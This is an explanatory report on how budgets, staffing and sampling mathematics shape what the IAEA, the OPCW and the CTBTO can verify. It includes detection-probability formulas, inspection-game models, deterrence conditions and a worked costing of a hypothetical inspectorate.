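# How budgets and staffing determine what international inspection bodies can check

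## What inspection bodies do and how money limits them

States set up international inspection bodies to check their own compliance with treaties. Inspectors visit reactors, chemical plants and other sites, compare what they find with what governments have declared, and report any mismatch to the member states. The member states also set the budget, and often keep it tight, so the countries being inspected decide how much inspection there will be.

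### The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the oldest of the three bodies covered here. Its Statute took effect in July 1957, and it has 180 member states, according to its annual report for 2024. Much of its work is unrelated to inspection, such as helping to equip cancer clinics and advising countries on new reactors. Its inspection work, called safeguards, checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs. Under the Statute, the agency can apply safeguards to a state's own nuclear activities only at that state's request, so its powers in any country depend on an agreement with that country.

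The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor distinguishes three types of safeguards agreement in *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons sign a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not in the treaty, have agreements for particular facilities and items. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily offer some of their civilian facilities for safeguards.

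A comprehensive agreement gives the IAEA authority over all of a state's nuclear material but few tools for finding what the government has not declared. A state may also accept a second agreement, the additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. For 2024 the IAEA reported 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 137 of which also had the protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Its conclusion for 31 states without the protocol was also limited to declared material, because the agency needs the protocol to reach the broader conclusion.

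Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The original 1974 version even suspends the agency's right to carry out verification, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about countries that still use it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and of the plants that made them under Articles IV and V. It also visits declared civilian chemical plants under Article VI, and these visits are called industry inspections. The budget decision of the OPCW (2025) provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026.

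The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions with a network of sensors, so the number of visits is a poor measure of how well it does its job. The useful measures are how many stations are running and how small an explosion they can detect.

### On a visit and at headquarters

The IAEA uses the term "in-field verification activity" for several kinds of visit, and NTI describes the main ones. A routine inspection checks what a state has declared. An ad hoc inspection checks the state's first report of its nuclear material and any changes since. The agency can call for a special inspection if it thinks the state's information is inadequate. Inspectors also compare buildings with the designs the state submitted, and under the additional protocol they can request complementary access to places they could not enter under a comprehensive agreement.

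Much of the work on site is checking that the material an operator has declared is there, in the declared amount and form. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the equipment for this, including a partly autonomous floating device that can check spent reactor fuel in a pond by the faint light the fuel gives off in water. Inspectors can measure the radiation from a container without opening it, or take a sample of the material for a laboratory. They also take environmental samples, which can carry traces of undeclared work. Cameras record activity between visits, and before leaving, inspectors check the old seals and fit new ones so that the next inspector can tell whether anyone has opened a container since.

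According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which do not require a site visit.

The rest of the work happens at headquarters in Vienna and at regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto. Analysts check each state's accounts of its material against the inspectors' measurements and review camera footage, satellite pictures and trade data. Laboratories in Austria and in member states process the samples. A group of staff for each country then combines the findings, judges whether they are consistent, and plans the next year's visits.

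Some of this desk work replaces travel, because inspectors don't have to visit a site to collect data that cameras and radiation sensors transmit directly to the agency. But the equipment also costs money. In mid-2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 items on its safeguards register, which had cost it over €259 million, and it expected replacement costs to exceed past funding levels starting in the late 2020s. A budget based only on inspectors' salaries would therefore be too low.

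### Coverage, frequency and detection probability

Three measures describe how much checking a body does. Inspection coverage is the share of sites or items under a treaty that inspectors check in a given period. Inspection frequency is how often they visit one site. Detection probability is the chance that they find a violation of a stated size within a stated time. Only detection probability directly measures whether cheating would be caught, and it does not always rise or fall with the other two.

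A hypothetical treaty covers ten plants, each with 100 drums of material. An inspector can weigh ten randomly chosen drums in a day, and the inspection body can afford ten inspector-days a year (an inspector-day is one inspector working at a site for one day). The operator of one plant has emptied one drum.

If the inspector spends one day at each of the ten plants, coverage is 100% and the chance of weighing the empty drum is 10%. If the inspector instead chooses five plants at random and spends two days at each, coverage drops to 50%, but the chance of finding the drum is still 10%, because there is a 50% chance of visiting the right plant and a 20% chance of weighing the right drum there. Visiting every plant twice a year for half a day lowers the detection probability to just under 10%, because some drums may be weighed twice. It also shortens the gap between visits from a year to six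 months, so the empty drum may be found sooner. If only two of the ten plants hold anything worth stealing, spending five days at each of them reduces coverage to 20% but raises the detection probability to 50%, provided that the inspectorate has guessed correctly where the risk lies.

Each of these plans covered about 10% of the drums. A coverage figure is of little use unless the reader knows whether it counts plants or drums.

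### From the detection goal to the coverage achieved

In principle, the size of an inspectorate follows from what it has to detect. Its detection goal determines how many visits inspectors must make and how thorough those visits must be. This sets the number of inspector-days and therefore the number of staff needed, and the budget is the cost of staff and equipment. To achieve the planned coverage, the inspectorate then needs member states to pay their contributions and governments to let inspectors in.

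Nuclear inspectors state the goal in terms of material and time. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. Inspectors also have a timeliness goal, which is the longest time that may pass between a diversion of material and its detection.

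The ten plants show how limited budgets, late payments and refused access each reduce the chance of detection. Suppose the member states want a 50% chance of finding one empty drum, whichever plant it is in. Inspectors must weigh 50 drums at each plant, which takes 50 inspector-days. If the approved budget pays for only 40, the chance falls to 40%. If late payments leave cash for only 30, it falls to 30%. If two plants refuse entry, the chance at those two is zero, however many days the body can pay for, and an operator who means to cheat knows to do it there.

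Each of these links has broken or come under strain in practice, sometimes for want of money and sometimes not.

Inspection bodies are limited first by their legal authority, because they cannot plan visits they have no right to make. The original small quantities protocol creates this problem for the International Atomic Energy Agency. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports that 11 states still used that text in 2025, so the agency reached conclusions for 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards.

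Inspectors spend only part of their time in the field inspecting. Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. That averages about 38 people in the field each day, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency's standard measure of days in the field includes travel and rest, so the number at work inside a plant on an average day was probably smaller.

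Inspection bodies cannot add trained staff as soon as they get more money, either. A new IAEA inspector first takes a six-month course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025, with another 11 starting in March. Governments can also reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which the IAEA said seriously affected its work at the country's enrichment plants.

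An inspection body may have to fit its work to its budget rather than base its budget on the work required. Member states approve a regular budget, which they must fund, and each owes a fixed share called its assessed contribution. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA describes rising demand for its services but a regular budget for 2026 that is the same as in 2025. It also lists €159.4 million of operational activities, across all its programmes, that the regular budget does not fund. These need voluntary contributions, which are money or services that states give in addition to their assessed contributions.

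A ceiling like this can affect how many visits an inspection body plans. The IAEA's revised procedure for planning inspections in each country starts from the routes by which a state could get material for a bomb, sets a detection target for each route, and derives the number of visits from those targets. When the agency applied the procedure, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all the states concerned, which the agency calls consistent with the need to stay within existing resources. This may reflect real efficiency, since one visit can serve several targets and cameras can replace some trips. But the agency considers cost-effectiveness when it sets the targets, so an outsider cannot tell from the result what it would do without a budget limit.

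Even after a budget is approved, an inspection body depends on member states to pay their dues on time. The decision that set the OPCW's 2026 budget calls on 32 member states to clear their arrears. It states that late payment affects the organisation's work and notes how far the organisation relies on its reserve fund to cover cash shortfalls.

The last limit is access, which a larger budget would not have secured in Iran. The IAEA stopped verification there in June 2025, when Israel began attacking the country, including several of its nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2025). A year later, the Director General told the Board of Governors that the agency had stopped all in-field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

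### The bodies in figures

The table compares the IAEA with the OPCW. The budget figures come from the two organisations' current budgets. The figures for the IAEA's staff, sites and visits come from its annual report for 2024, and those for calendar days come from Aparo. A dash marks a figure that the OPCW's budget decision does not contain. The table omits the CTBTO because it runs a network of sensors, which counts of sites and visits do not measure.

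| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | €442.1 million (2026) | €82.9 million (2026) |
| Part for verification | €171.4 million (2026) | €33.2 million (2026) |
| Staff | 2,562, all departments (2024) | – |
| Inspectors | over 14,000 calendar days in the field (2023) | "an adequate number", no figure (2026–2027) |
| Sites | more than 1,380 facilities and locations with activities (2024) | – |
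| Visits | over 3,150 in-field verification activities (2024) | 210 industry inspections planned (2026) |

Few of these figures are comparable. The two verification budgets come closest, because both are for 2026 and both exclude general administration. The total budgets and staff numbers are not comparable, because the IAEA's budget and its 2,562 staff also cover work on nuclear power, medicine and farming. The visit figures also cover different things. The IAEA's figure is for visits that took place, and it counts short checks of a building's design together with full inspections. The OPCW's figure is for planned visits and excludes all those under Articles IV and V.

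The IAEA and OPCW sums in the table both cover much besides the visits counted, so dividing them by the number of visits does not show what a visit costs. The results, roughly €54,000 for the IAEA and €158,000 for the OPCW, are no basis for concluding that chemical inspections cost three times as much.

The table also doesn't show what share of the sites open to inspection each body covered. The IAEA carried out activities at 1,380 facilities and locations in 2024, but calculating a percentage would also require the number where it could have gone. The average of about 2.3 activities per site is also a poor guide to how often any one site is checked, because the agency deliberately concentrates on plutonium, highly enriched uranium and the plants that produce them.

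Even within one organisation, the number of inspections can grow faster than the budget. The OPCW plans 241 industry inspections in 2027, 15% more than in 2026, while its verification budget grows by 3%.

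## Calculating how many inspections a detection goal needs

Whether 210 chemical inspections or 3,150 nuclear field activities a year are enough depends on what the inspectors are meant to find. Nuclear material is the easiest example to work through because the IAEA has published values for all three parts of a detection goal (size, time and probability), but the same arithmetic applies to anything inspectors can count.

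### Quantity, time and probability

The quantity in the IAEA's goal is the significant quantity. The IAEA's safeguards glossary of 2022 gives these values:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
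| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These amounts allow for material lost in processing, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The 25 kg for highly enriched uranium is the weight of the uranium-235 alone, so the total uranium would weigh about 28 kg at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%.

The time limit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium metal needs little more work, but a state would first have to enrich low-enriched uranium further. The next table combines the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the timeliness goals in its 2001 edition.

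| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are pessimistic in one respect, because they assume the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They also leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, the one-month goal is lenient for the most dangerous material. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the metal parts about three weeks before the next one, so the inspectors would meet their goal but arrive too late to stop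 the work.

The 2001 glossary allows longer goals than those in the table for countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. Under the 2022 edition, the agency can express the detection targets in its plan for each country as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

The 2022 glossary lists three common levels of detection probability: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). The level chosen greatly affects the amount of work.

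### Sampling the items at one site

Suppose a plant stores 100 drums, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. An operator who wants one significant quantity has to empty ten of them. Inspectors measure the contents of a random sample of drums and detect the diversion if at least one is empty.

In general, a site has N items, of which r are falsified, and inspectors check n of them. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − r, n) of those contain only sound items. The chance of picking at least one falsified item is therefore:

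detection probability = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

This gives the probability for a known sample size, but a planner usually needs the reverse. A simpler approximation comes from looking at each falsified item in turn. Any one of them escapes a sample of n with probability 1 − n/N. If the r items escaped independently of each other, the chance that inspectors missed them all would be (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to the permitted miss rate b, and solving for n, gives:

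n = N × (1 − b^(1/r)), rounded up

The IAEA uses this formula. To find r, it divides the amount the operator would have to take by the average amount in each item, and rounds up. The formula gives slightly more checks than needed, because once one falsified item is left out of the sample, the others are a little more likely to be in it.

For the 100 drums, a 90% detection probability means a permitted miss rate of 0.1. The formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 20.6, so the inspectors check 21 drums, although by the exact calculation 20 would be enough. For a 50% chance, they need to check only seven. If each drum held 8 kg, the operator would need to empty only one, and the inspectors would have to check 90 drums for a 90% chance of finding it.

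The table shows how many of 100 items inspectors must check, according to the formula.

| Falsified items | For 20% detection | For 50% detection | For 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 11 | 30 | 69 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 37 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Smaller violations take more checks to find because fewer items are falsified. A 90% chance of detection takes 21 checks if ten drums are falsified, but 37 if only five are. If member states ask an inspectorate to find smaller violations without giving it more money, they are in effect accepting a lower probability of detection.

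High detection probabilities also require many more checks. With ten empty drums, the first seven checks give a 53% chance of detection, the next seven add 26 percentage points and the seven after that add 12. An extra check makes a difference only if all the earlier ones have missed, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. If only one drum is empty, each check adds one percentage point, so returns do not diminish, as in the earlier example of the ten plants.

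The size of the stock also matters, because the goal is a fixed weight of material. If the plant expands to 1,000 drums of 0.8 kg each, the operator still needs to empty only ten, but the inspectors need 206 checks for a 90% chance of detection. If they still check only 21, the chance falls to about 19%. An inspectorate whose budget stays level while the stocks it inspects grow will therefore detect less, even if it visits every site as often as before.

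An operator can also take a little from many drums instead of everything from a few. Removing 80 grams from each of the 100 drums also yields 8 kg. Every drum sampled would then be falsified, but the inspector would need an instrument precise enough to detect the loss of a tenth of the contents. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the material is gone, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Inspectors can divide their sample between quick tests for gross defects and a smaller number of precise measurements. The cost of an inspection plan therefore depends on the instruments used as well as the number of checks.

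### From one site to a year of visits

As at the ten plants, the yearly detection probability is the chance of a visit times the chance that a visit finds the violation. If inspectors visit 30% of sites each year, chosen at random, and a visit has a 90% chance of finding the violation, the yearly detection probability is 27%. They would have to visit 56% of the sites to raise it to 50%. If a visit had only a 50% chance of finding the violation, visiting every site once a year would give a yearly detection probability of no more than 50%.

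Each extra drum measured on a visit adds less to the chance of detection, so many short visits tend to work better than a few thorough ones. If one of 100 plants like the one above has ten empty drums, and an inspectorate can measure 700 drums a year, measuring seven drums at every plant gives a 53% chance of finding the violation. Measuring 21 drums at each of 33 plants gives only 30%. But travel can reverse the result. If getting to a plant costs as much as measuring 14 drums, the money for 100 short visits would also pay for 60 thorough ones, which would give a slightly better chance, 55%.

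The time limit sets a minimum number of visits. A hypothetical country has two plants with separated plutonium, ten reactors with spent fuel and 20 stores of low-enriched uranium. Under the 2001 timeliness goals, inspectors who relied on evenly spaced visits would go to each plutonium plant 12 times a year, each reactor four times and each uranium store once. That makes 84 visits a year if cameras and seals don't replace any of them.

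Evenly spaced visits have a weakness, because the operator can predict them. An operator who can finish the work and restore the site between two visits has nothing to fear from either. Random dates remove this safe period. Suppose that inspectors arrive at random at an average rate of v visits a year, and that each visit finds the violation with probability q. Successful visits then arrive at a rate of v × q a year, which gives:

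mean time to detection = 1 / (v × q) years

probability of detection within t years = 1 − e^(−v × q × t)

If inspectors make an average of two visits a year at random times, and each visit has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the mean time to detection is one year. The chance of detection within the first year is 63%.

Random visits can take longer than evenly spaced ones to detect a lasting violation, but they are better at catching short violations that leave no trace. Suppose that a visit always finds a violation if one is under way or has left traces. With 12 evenly spaced visits a year, a lasting violation is found within a month. With 12 random visits, detection takes a month on average, and there is a 37% chance that it takes longer. If the violation takes only a week and leaves no trace, an operator who knows the dates of evenly spaced visits can avoid detection altogether,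 while random visits have about a 21% chance of catching it.

With only random visits, a 90% chance of detection within each timeliness goal would require about 28 visits a year to a plutonium plant, nine to a reactor and slightly more than two to a uranium store. The hypothetical country would need about 193 visits a year instead of 84. Comprehensive safeguards agreements allow the IAEA to compromise by making some of its routine inspections without notice and scheduling the rest.

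### Inspection games and why inspectors randomise

The sampling formula assumes that a violation already exists. A real operator decides whether, when and where to cheat after considering what the inspectors are likely to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can model this. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the research organisation RAND, Dresher (1962) analysed an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or earth tremors that could be nuclear tests. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later applications of such models to auditing and pollution control.

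*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game, whose smallest useful version has two periods and one inspection. The operator can see whether the inspector has come, and violates at most once. For the operator, an undetected violation is worth 1, a detected one is worth −1, and obeying the rules throughout is worth 0.

If the inspector always makes the visit in the same period, the operator violates in the other one. The best plan is to visit in the first period with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second.

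Against this plan, an operator who violates in the first period succeeds two times out of three, for an average gain of 1/3. If the operator waits, the inspector will have already used the visit one time out of three, and the operator can then violate safely and gain 1. The other two times, the operator obeys and gains nothing, so the average is again 1/3. The operator therefore can't do better by choosing one timing over the other.

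Von Stengel's general formula extends this to longer games. With 12 months, three inspections and the same payoffs, the operator's expected gain is 0.55 of the value of a successful violation. With six inspections, it falls to 0.18. It reaches zero only when the inspector can come every month, because with fewer visits, they might run out early and an operator who counts them would know.

If the operator can count visits against an annual quota, using up the quota early is dangerous because the operator then knows that nobody will come before the new year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomising device to decide when visits take place. An inspectorate with a quota could get some of the same protection by keeping a few visits in reserve until the last day of the year, or by not revealing how many it has left.

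Inspectors can also gain by announcing the probability of a visit in each period while keeping the dates secret. They would commit to these probabilities, for example by using a "roulette wheel" whose odds the operator can verify. The odds are the same as in the game without an announcement, and they make cheating and obeying equally attractive to the operator. The mathematician Michael Maschler analysed this arrangement in 1966, and von Stengel extends his result to operators who may violate more than once.

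In this model, the operator cheats some of the time if there is no announcement, but obeys after one for as long as visits remain, because the inspector could otherwise raise the odds slightly and make obeying strictly better. The operator's average payoff is the same either way. The inspector does better with an announcement, because even a detected violation is worse for a treaty body than compliance.

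The benefit disappears if the operator doubts that the inspectorate will keep to its announced schedule. Once the operator is obeying the rules, each visit appears to waste money, and an inspectorate free to change its plans would stop visiting. Member states face the same temptation when they set the budget after years of clean results. A multi-year budget that protects the visit rate would make the schedule more credible.

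### The detection probability that deters cheating

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for deterrence. Let G be what a state gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the probability of detection. Obeying the rules is worth 0. The state gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cheating does not pay if (1 − p) × G − p × L is zero or less. Rearranged, the condition is:

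p ≥ G / (G + L)

This is a special case of the threshold that von Stengel derives for a general game with two players and two choices each. To be deterred, a state that stands to lose as much as it could gain needs to face at least a 50% chance of detection. That minimum falls to 20% if the loss is four times the gain and rises to 90% if the loss is only a ninth of the gain. These are the three levels in the IAEA's glossary, although the agency does not derive them this way.

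The p in the condition is the probability of detection, which is lower than the probability of a visit. If inspectors visit half of the sites each year and a visit finds 90% of violations, p is 45%, and deterrence requires a loss at least 1.2 times the gain.

Detection also has to come early enough to matter. A state that already has a bomb when inspectors detect its violation may lose little, and it keeps the bomb. A planner should therefore count only the chance of detection within the time limit. This fits the IAEA's stated purpose of deterring states through the risk of early detection. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, cover a family of models in which the operator tries to maximize the time between the start of a violation and its detection, while the inspectorate tries to minimize it.

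### Testing the assumptions

Nobody knows G and L. They depend on how much a government wants the weapon, how it views its enemies and what penalties it expects, and they can change with a war or an election. The required detection probability is 50% if an analyst thinks the loss would equal the gain, but 10% if another thinks it would be nine times as large. At a plant where a single falsified drum out of 100 would be enough, inspectors would need to check 50 drums under the first estimate and ten under the second.

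The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects the effect to grow with its ability to detect. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Akira Okada writes that if the operator is assumed to cheat, the best inspection plan depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, while modelling whether the operator will cheat at all also requires political quantities. This is a good reason to size an inspectorate by the detection probability it should achieve, and then use the deterrence condition as a rough check with a range of values for G and L.

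The condition also assumes that detection always leads to punishment. Inspectors report what they find, but governments decide what to do about it. Suppose that they punish a detected violation only with probability s, and that a state that escapes punishment keeps its gain. The condition then becomes:

p × s ≥ G / (G + L)

If a violator loses four times as much when punished as it gains when it escapes punishment, and detection always leads to punishment, deterrence requires a 20% chance of detection. If only half of detected violations are punished, the required chance doubles to 40%. If fewer than one in five are punished, even certain detection does not deter, so member states that doubt they would punish violations that often cannot make up for it by paying for more inspectors.

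The sampling formula assumes that every measurement is correct. In practice, an inspector may measure an emptied or partly emptied drum and fail to notice that material is missing. If inspectors recognise a falsified drum only half the time they measure one, the 21 checks in the earlier example give a detection probability of about two thirds instead of 90%. Restoring it to 90% takes roughly 40 checks. The IAEA's glossary warns that the detection probability a planner puts into the formula is not necessarily the one inspectors achieve.

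Instruments can also raise false alarms. If each measurement had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a sound drum, 21 measurements at a compliant plant would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Someone has to investigate each alarm, so the budget has to cover that work. A higher alarm threshold reduces the work but lets more real violations go undetected.

More visits may not help much where the material is a liquid or a powder that operators process in large amounts. Inspectors at these plants compare the recorded amount with the amount present. Some difference is normal because no measurement is exact. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the glossary gives an expected uncertainty of about 1%, based on operating experience from the 1970s. If such a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, the uncertainty would be 8 kg, or one significant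 quantity. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. Better instruments, more frequent stocktaking or cameras on the process would probably be a better use of money than sampling more drums.

Random sampling also assumes that the items stay as they are while the inspectors choose. Dresher considered that a cheating state might tamper with the population that inspectors sample. The IAEA's glossary mentions dummy fuel assemblies and material that an operator borrows from another plant for the length of an inspection. The agency can respond to borrowing by inspecting several plants at the same time, which takes more inspectors on the same day even if the number of visits in the year does not change.

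Most of the models also assume one inspectorate and one operator. A real inspectorate divides its staff among many countries, and von Stengel mentions several inspected parties as a possible extension of his model. If a crisis in one country draws inspectors away from the others, the probability of detection falls in those other countries, and their governments can work out from the news when this is happening.

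Finally, N counts only the items that a state has declared. The sample therefore excludes any undeclared plant, and inspectors can have a 90% chance of detecting a violation at declared sites but almost no chance of finding one elsewhere. Better inspections at declared sites also give a state determined to cheat more reason to build a secret one.

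## Converting inspections into inspector-days, staff and cost

The hypothetical country with two plutonium plants, ten reactors and 20 uranium stores needs 84 evenly spaced visits a year to meet the timeliness goals. To work out the staff and budget for those visits, a planner also needs to know how many inspectors go on each visit, how long they stay, and who has to support them.

### From visits to inspectors

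Inspector-days are the number of visits multiplied by the team size and the days on site. Suppose inspectors work in pairs and spend two days at a plutonium plant but one day at a reactor or a store.

| Sites | Visits a year | Inspectors per visit | Days on site | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plutonium plants | 24 | 2 | 2 | 96 |
| 10 reactors | 40 | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 20 uranium stores | 20 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
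| Total | 84 | | | 216 |

If each day on site requires another day of travel or rest, the 216 inspector-days become 432 calendar-days in the field. Visiting several sites on one trip would lower that figure, and remote sites would raise it.

No inspector is in the field all year. Weekends, leave, public holidays and sickness might take up 150 days, and training another 15. If half of the remaining 200 days go on preparing visits and writing up the results, 100 are left for the field. The number of inspectors is then:

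inspectors = visits × team size × days on site × travel factor / field days per inspector

The travel factor is the number of calendar-days in the field for each day on site, which is two in this example. The country needs 4.3 inspectors, which in practice means five. If the inspectorate instead used random visits and wanted a 90% chance of detection within each timeliness goal, it would need about 193 visits and ten inspectors.

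An inspectorate that covered 20 such countries with evenly spaced visits would need 87 inspectors rather than 100, because inspectors could divide their time between countries. It would have to budget for more than 87 posts, since some are always vacant and others are held by trainees who can't yet inspect. If these make up a tenth of all posts, the inspectorate would need 96 posts.

### The ceilings in the model agreement

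States have also limited how much routine inspection they must accept. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, sets the limits in man-days and man-years. A man-day, the same as an inspector-day, is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. A man-year is 300 man-days. An inspector with 100 field days, half of them spent on travel or rest, provides 50 days on site, so one man-year of inspection takes six such inspectors.

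The limits depend on the type of facility and on E, which is either the amount of nuclear material the facility holds or the amount it handles in a year, whichever is greater. E is measured in effective kilograms. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg of uranium counts as 81 effective kilograms at 90% enrichment and 0.16 at 4%.

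| Facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days (a sixth of a man-year) |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 (1.5 man-years) if that is more |
| All other facilities | 100 inspector-days (a third of a man-year), plus an allowance that grows with E |

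The maximum is never less than 450 inspector-days, so the IAEA may spend up to that many even at a small plutonium plant, but it doesn't have to spend any particular number. The formula gives more than 450 days only when E is above 225 effective kilograms.

The earlier plant with 100 drums holds 80 kg of plutonium. If it handles no more than that in a year, E is 80 and the formula gives 268 inspector-days. This is below the floor of 450, so the ceiling is 450 inspector-days a year, of which the plan above uses 48. Each visit provides four inspector-days. At ten drums per inspector-day, measuring the 21 drums required for a 90% chance of detection takes just over two inspector-days, which leaves time for records and seals.

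If the plant expands to 1,000 drums, E rises to 800 and the ceiling to 849 inspector-days, slightly less than double. But inspectors now have to measure 206 drums on each visit, which takes about 21 inspector-days. With two more for records and seals, 12 visits take 276 inspector-days, almost six times as many as before and a third of the ceiling instead of a ninth. Because the ceiling rises only with the square root of E, it becomes tighter as plants grow. Inspectors can avoid much of this work by sealing the drums they measure and checking only the seals the next month.

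A planner who staffed for the ceilings would hire far too many inspectors. If the 20 uranium stores are sealed and each holds more than five effective kilograms, the ceilings for the whole country add up to 2,400 inspector-days, which would take 48 inspectors instead of five. The ceilings also do not reflect the detection probability inspectors should achieve.

The model agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. The actual effort at a facility depends on whether the material is in separate items or in bulk, how well the state keeps its accounts, and how much material it exchanges with other countries. A state that thinks inspectors are concentrating too heavily on particular facilities can ask for consultations. The ceilings cover only routine inspections, so the IAEA may exceed them with a special inspection.

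### What the verification budget pays for

Less than half of the IAEA's verification budget goes to the divisions that carry out inspections. The IAEA has allotted €171.4 million to nuclear verification in its operational regular budget for 2026, divided as follows.

| Part of the verification budget | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three divisions that apply safeguards, each to its own group of states | 68.6 | 40% |
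| Instruments | 25.0 | 15% |
| Information technology | 18.2 | 11% |
| Information analysis | 14.4 | 8% |
| Shared corporate services | 13.5 | 8% |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 | 7% |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 | 6% |
| Management and coordination | 4.5 | 3% |
| Other verification activities | 3.2 | 2% |
| Special projects | 1.9 | 1% |

For each euro that the three divisions receive, the IAEA budgets another €1.50 for the rest of its verification work. A planner can therefore multiply the cost of an inspection division by 2.5 to get a first estimate of the total verification budget. A new body would probably need more at the start, because it would have to buy instruments and set up laboratories before its first inspection.

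According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the agency sent out about 6,500 pieces of equipment to support its visits that year, and inspectors and technicians carried some 4,500 of them by hand. Installing, maintaining and supporting equipment took 1,003.5 days of fieldwork, excluding travel and rest.

Salaries are the largest item of spending. The table compares the whole agency's operational regular budget for 2026 with its 2018 spending on safeguards, including voluntary contributions. The 2018 column is the better guide for an inspectorate.

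| Type of spending | Whole IAEA, 2026 | Safeguards only, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 74% | 70% |
| Equipment and intangible assets such as software | 4% | 7% |
| Contracts | 6% | 7% |
| Travel | 4% | 6% |
| Other | 11% | 10% |

These figures allow a rough budget for the hypothetical inspectorate with 20 countries. The IAEA's salary bill of €324.1 million for 2,562 staff averages about €127,000 per person. This average includes junior staff, so €150,000 is a reasonable assumption for an inspector. The 96 posts would then cost €14.4 million. In 2018 the IAEA spent about €9.5 million on safeguards travel for 13,611.5 calendar-days in the field, or about €700 a day. At that rate, travel for the inspectorate's 8,640 calendar-days would cost €6 million. Salaries and travel total €20.4 million, and multiplying by 2.5 to cover analysts, laboratories, equipment and management gives about €51 million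 a year.

### What one visit costs

Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 in-field verifications for 2025, when the IAEA's verification budget was also €171.4 million. Dividing the budget by that count gives about €57,000 per verification. The earlier figure of €54,000 used the higher count for 2024.

This average combines very different kinds of visit. In 2018 the IAEA carried out 2,195 inspections, 633 design checks and 183 complementary accesses. A body that made more short visits could halve its average cost per visit without becoming more efficient.

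The average of €57,000 per visit also includes work that would continue without visits, such as studying satellite images and checking states' accounts. It therefore greatly overstates what the agency would save by making fewer visits. The main immediate saving would be on travel, which cost about €3,100 per activity in 2018. Cancelling 100 visits would save roughly €0.3 million, rather than the €5.7 million implied by the average, because the agency would still pay its inspectors and keep its laboratories open.

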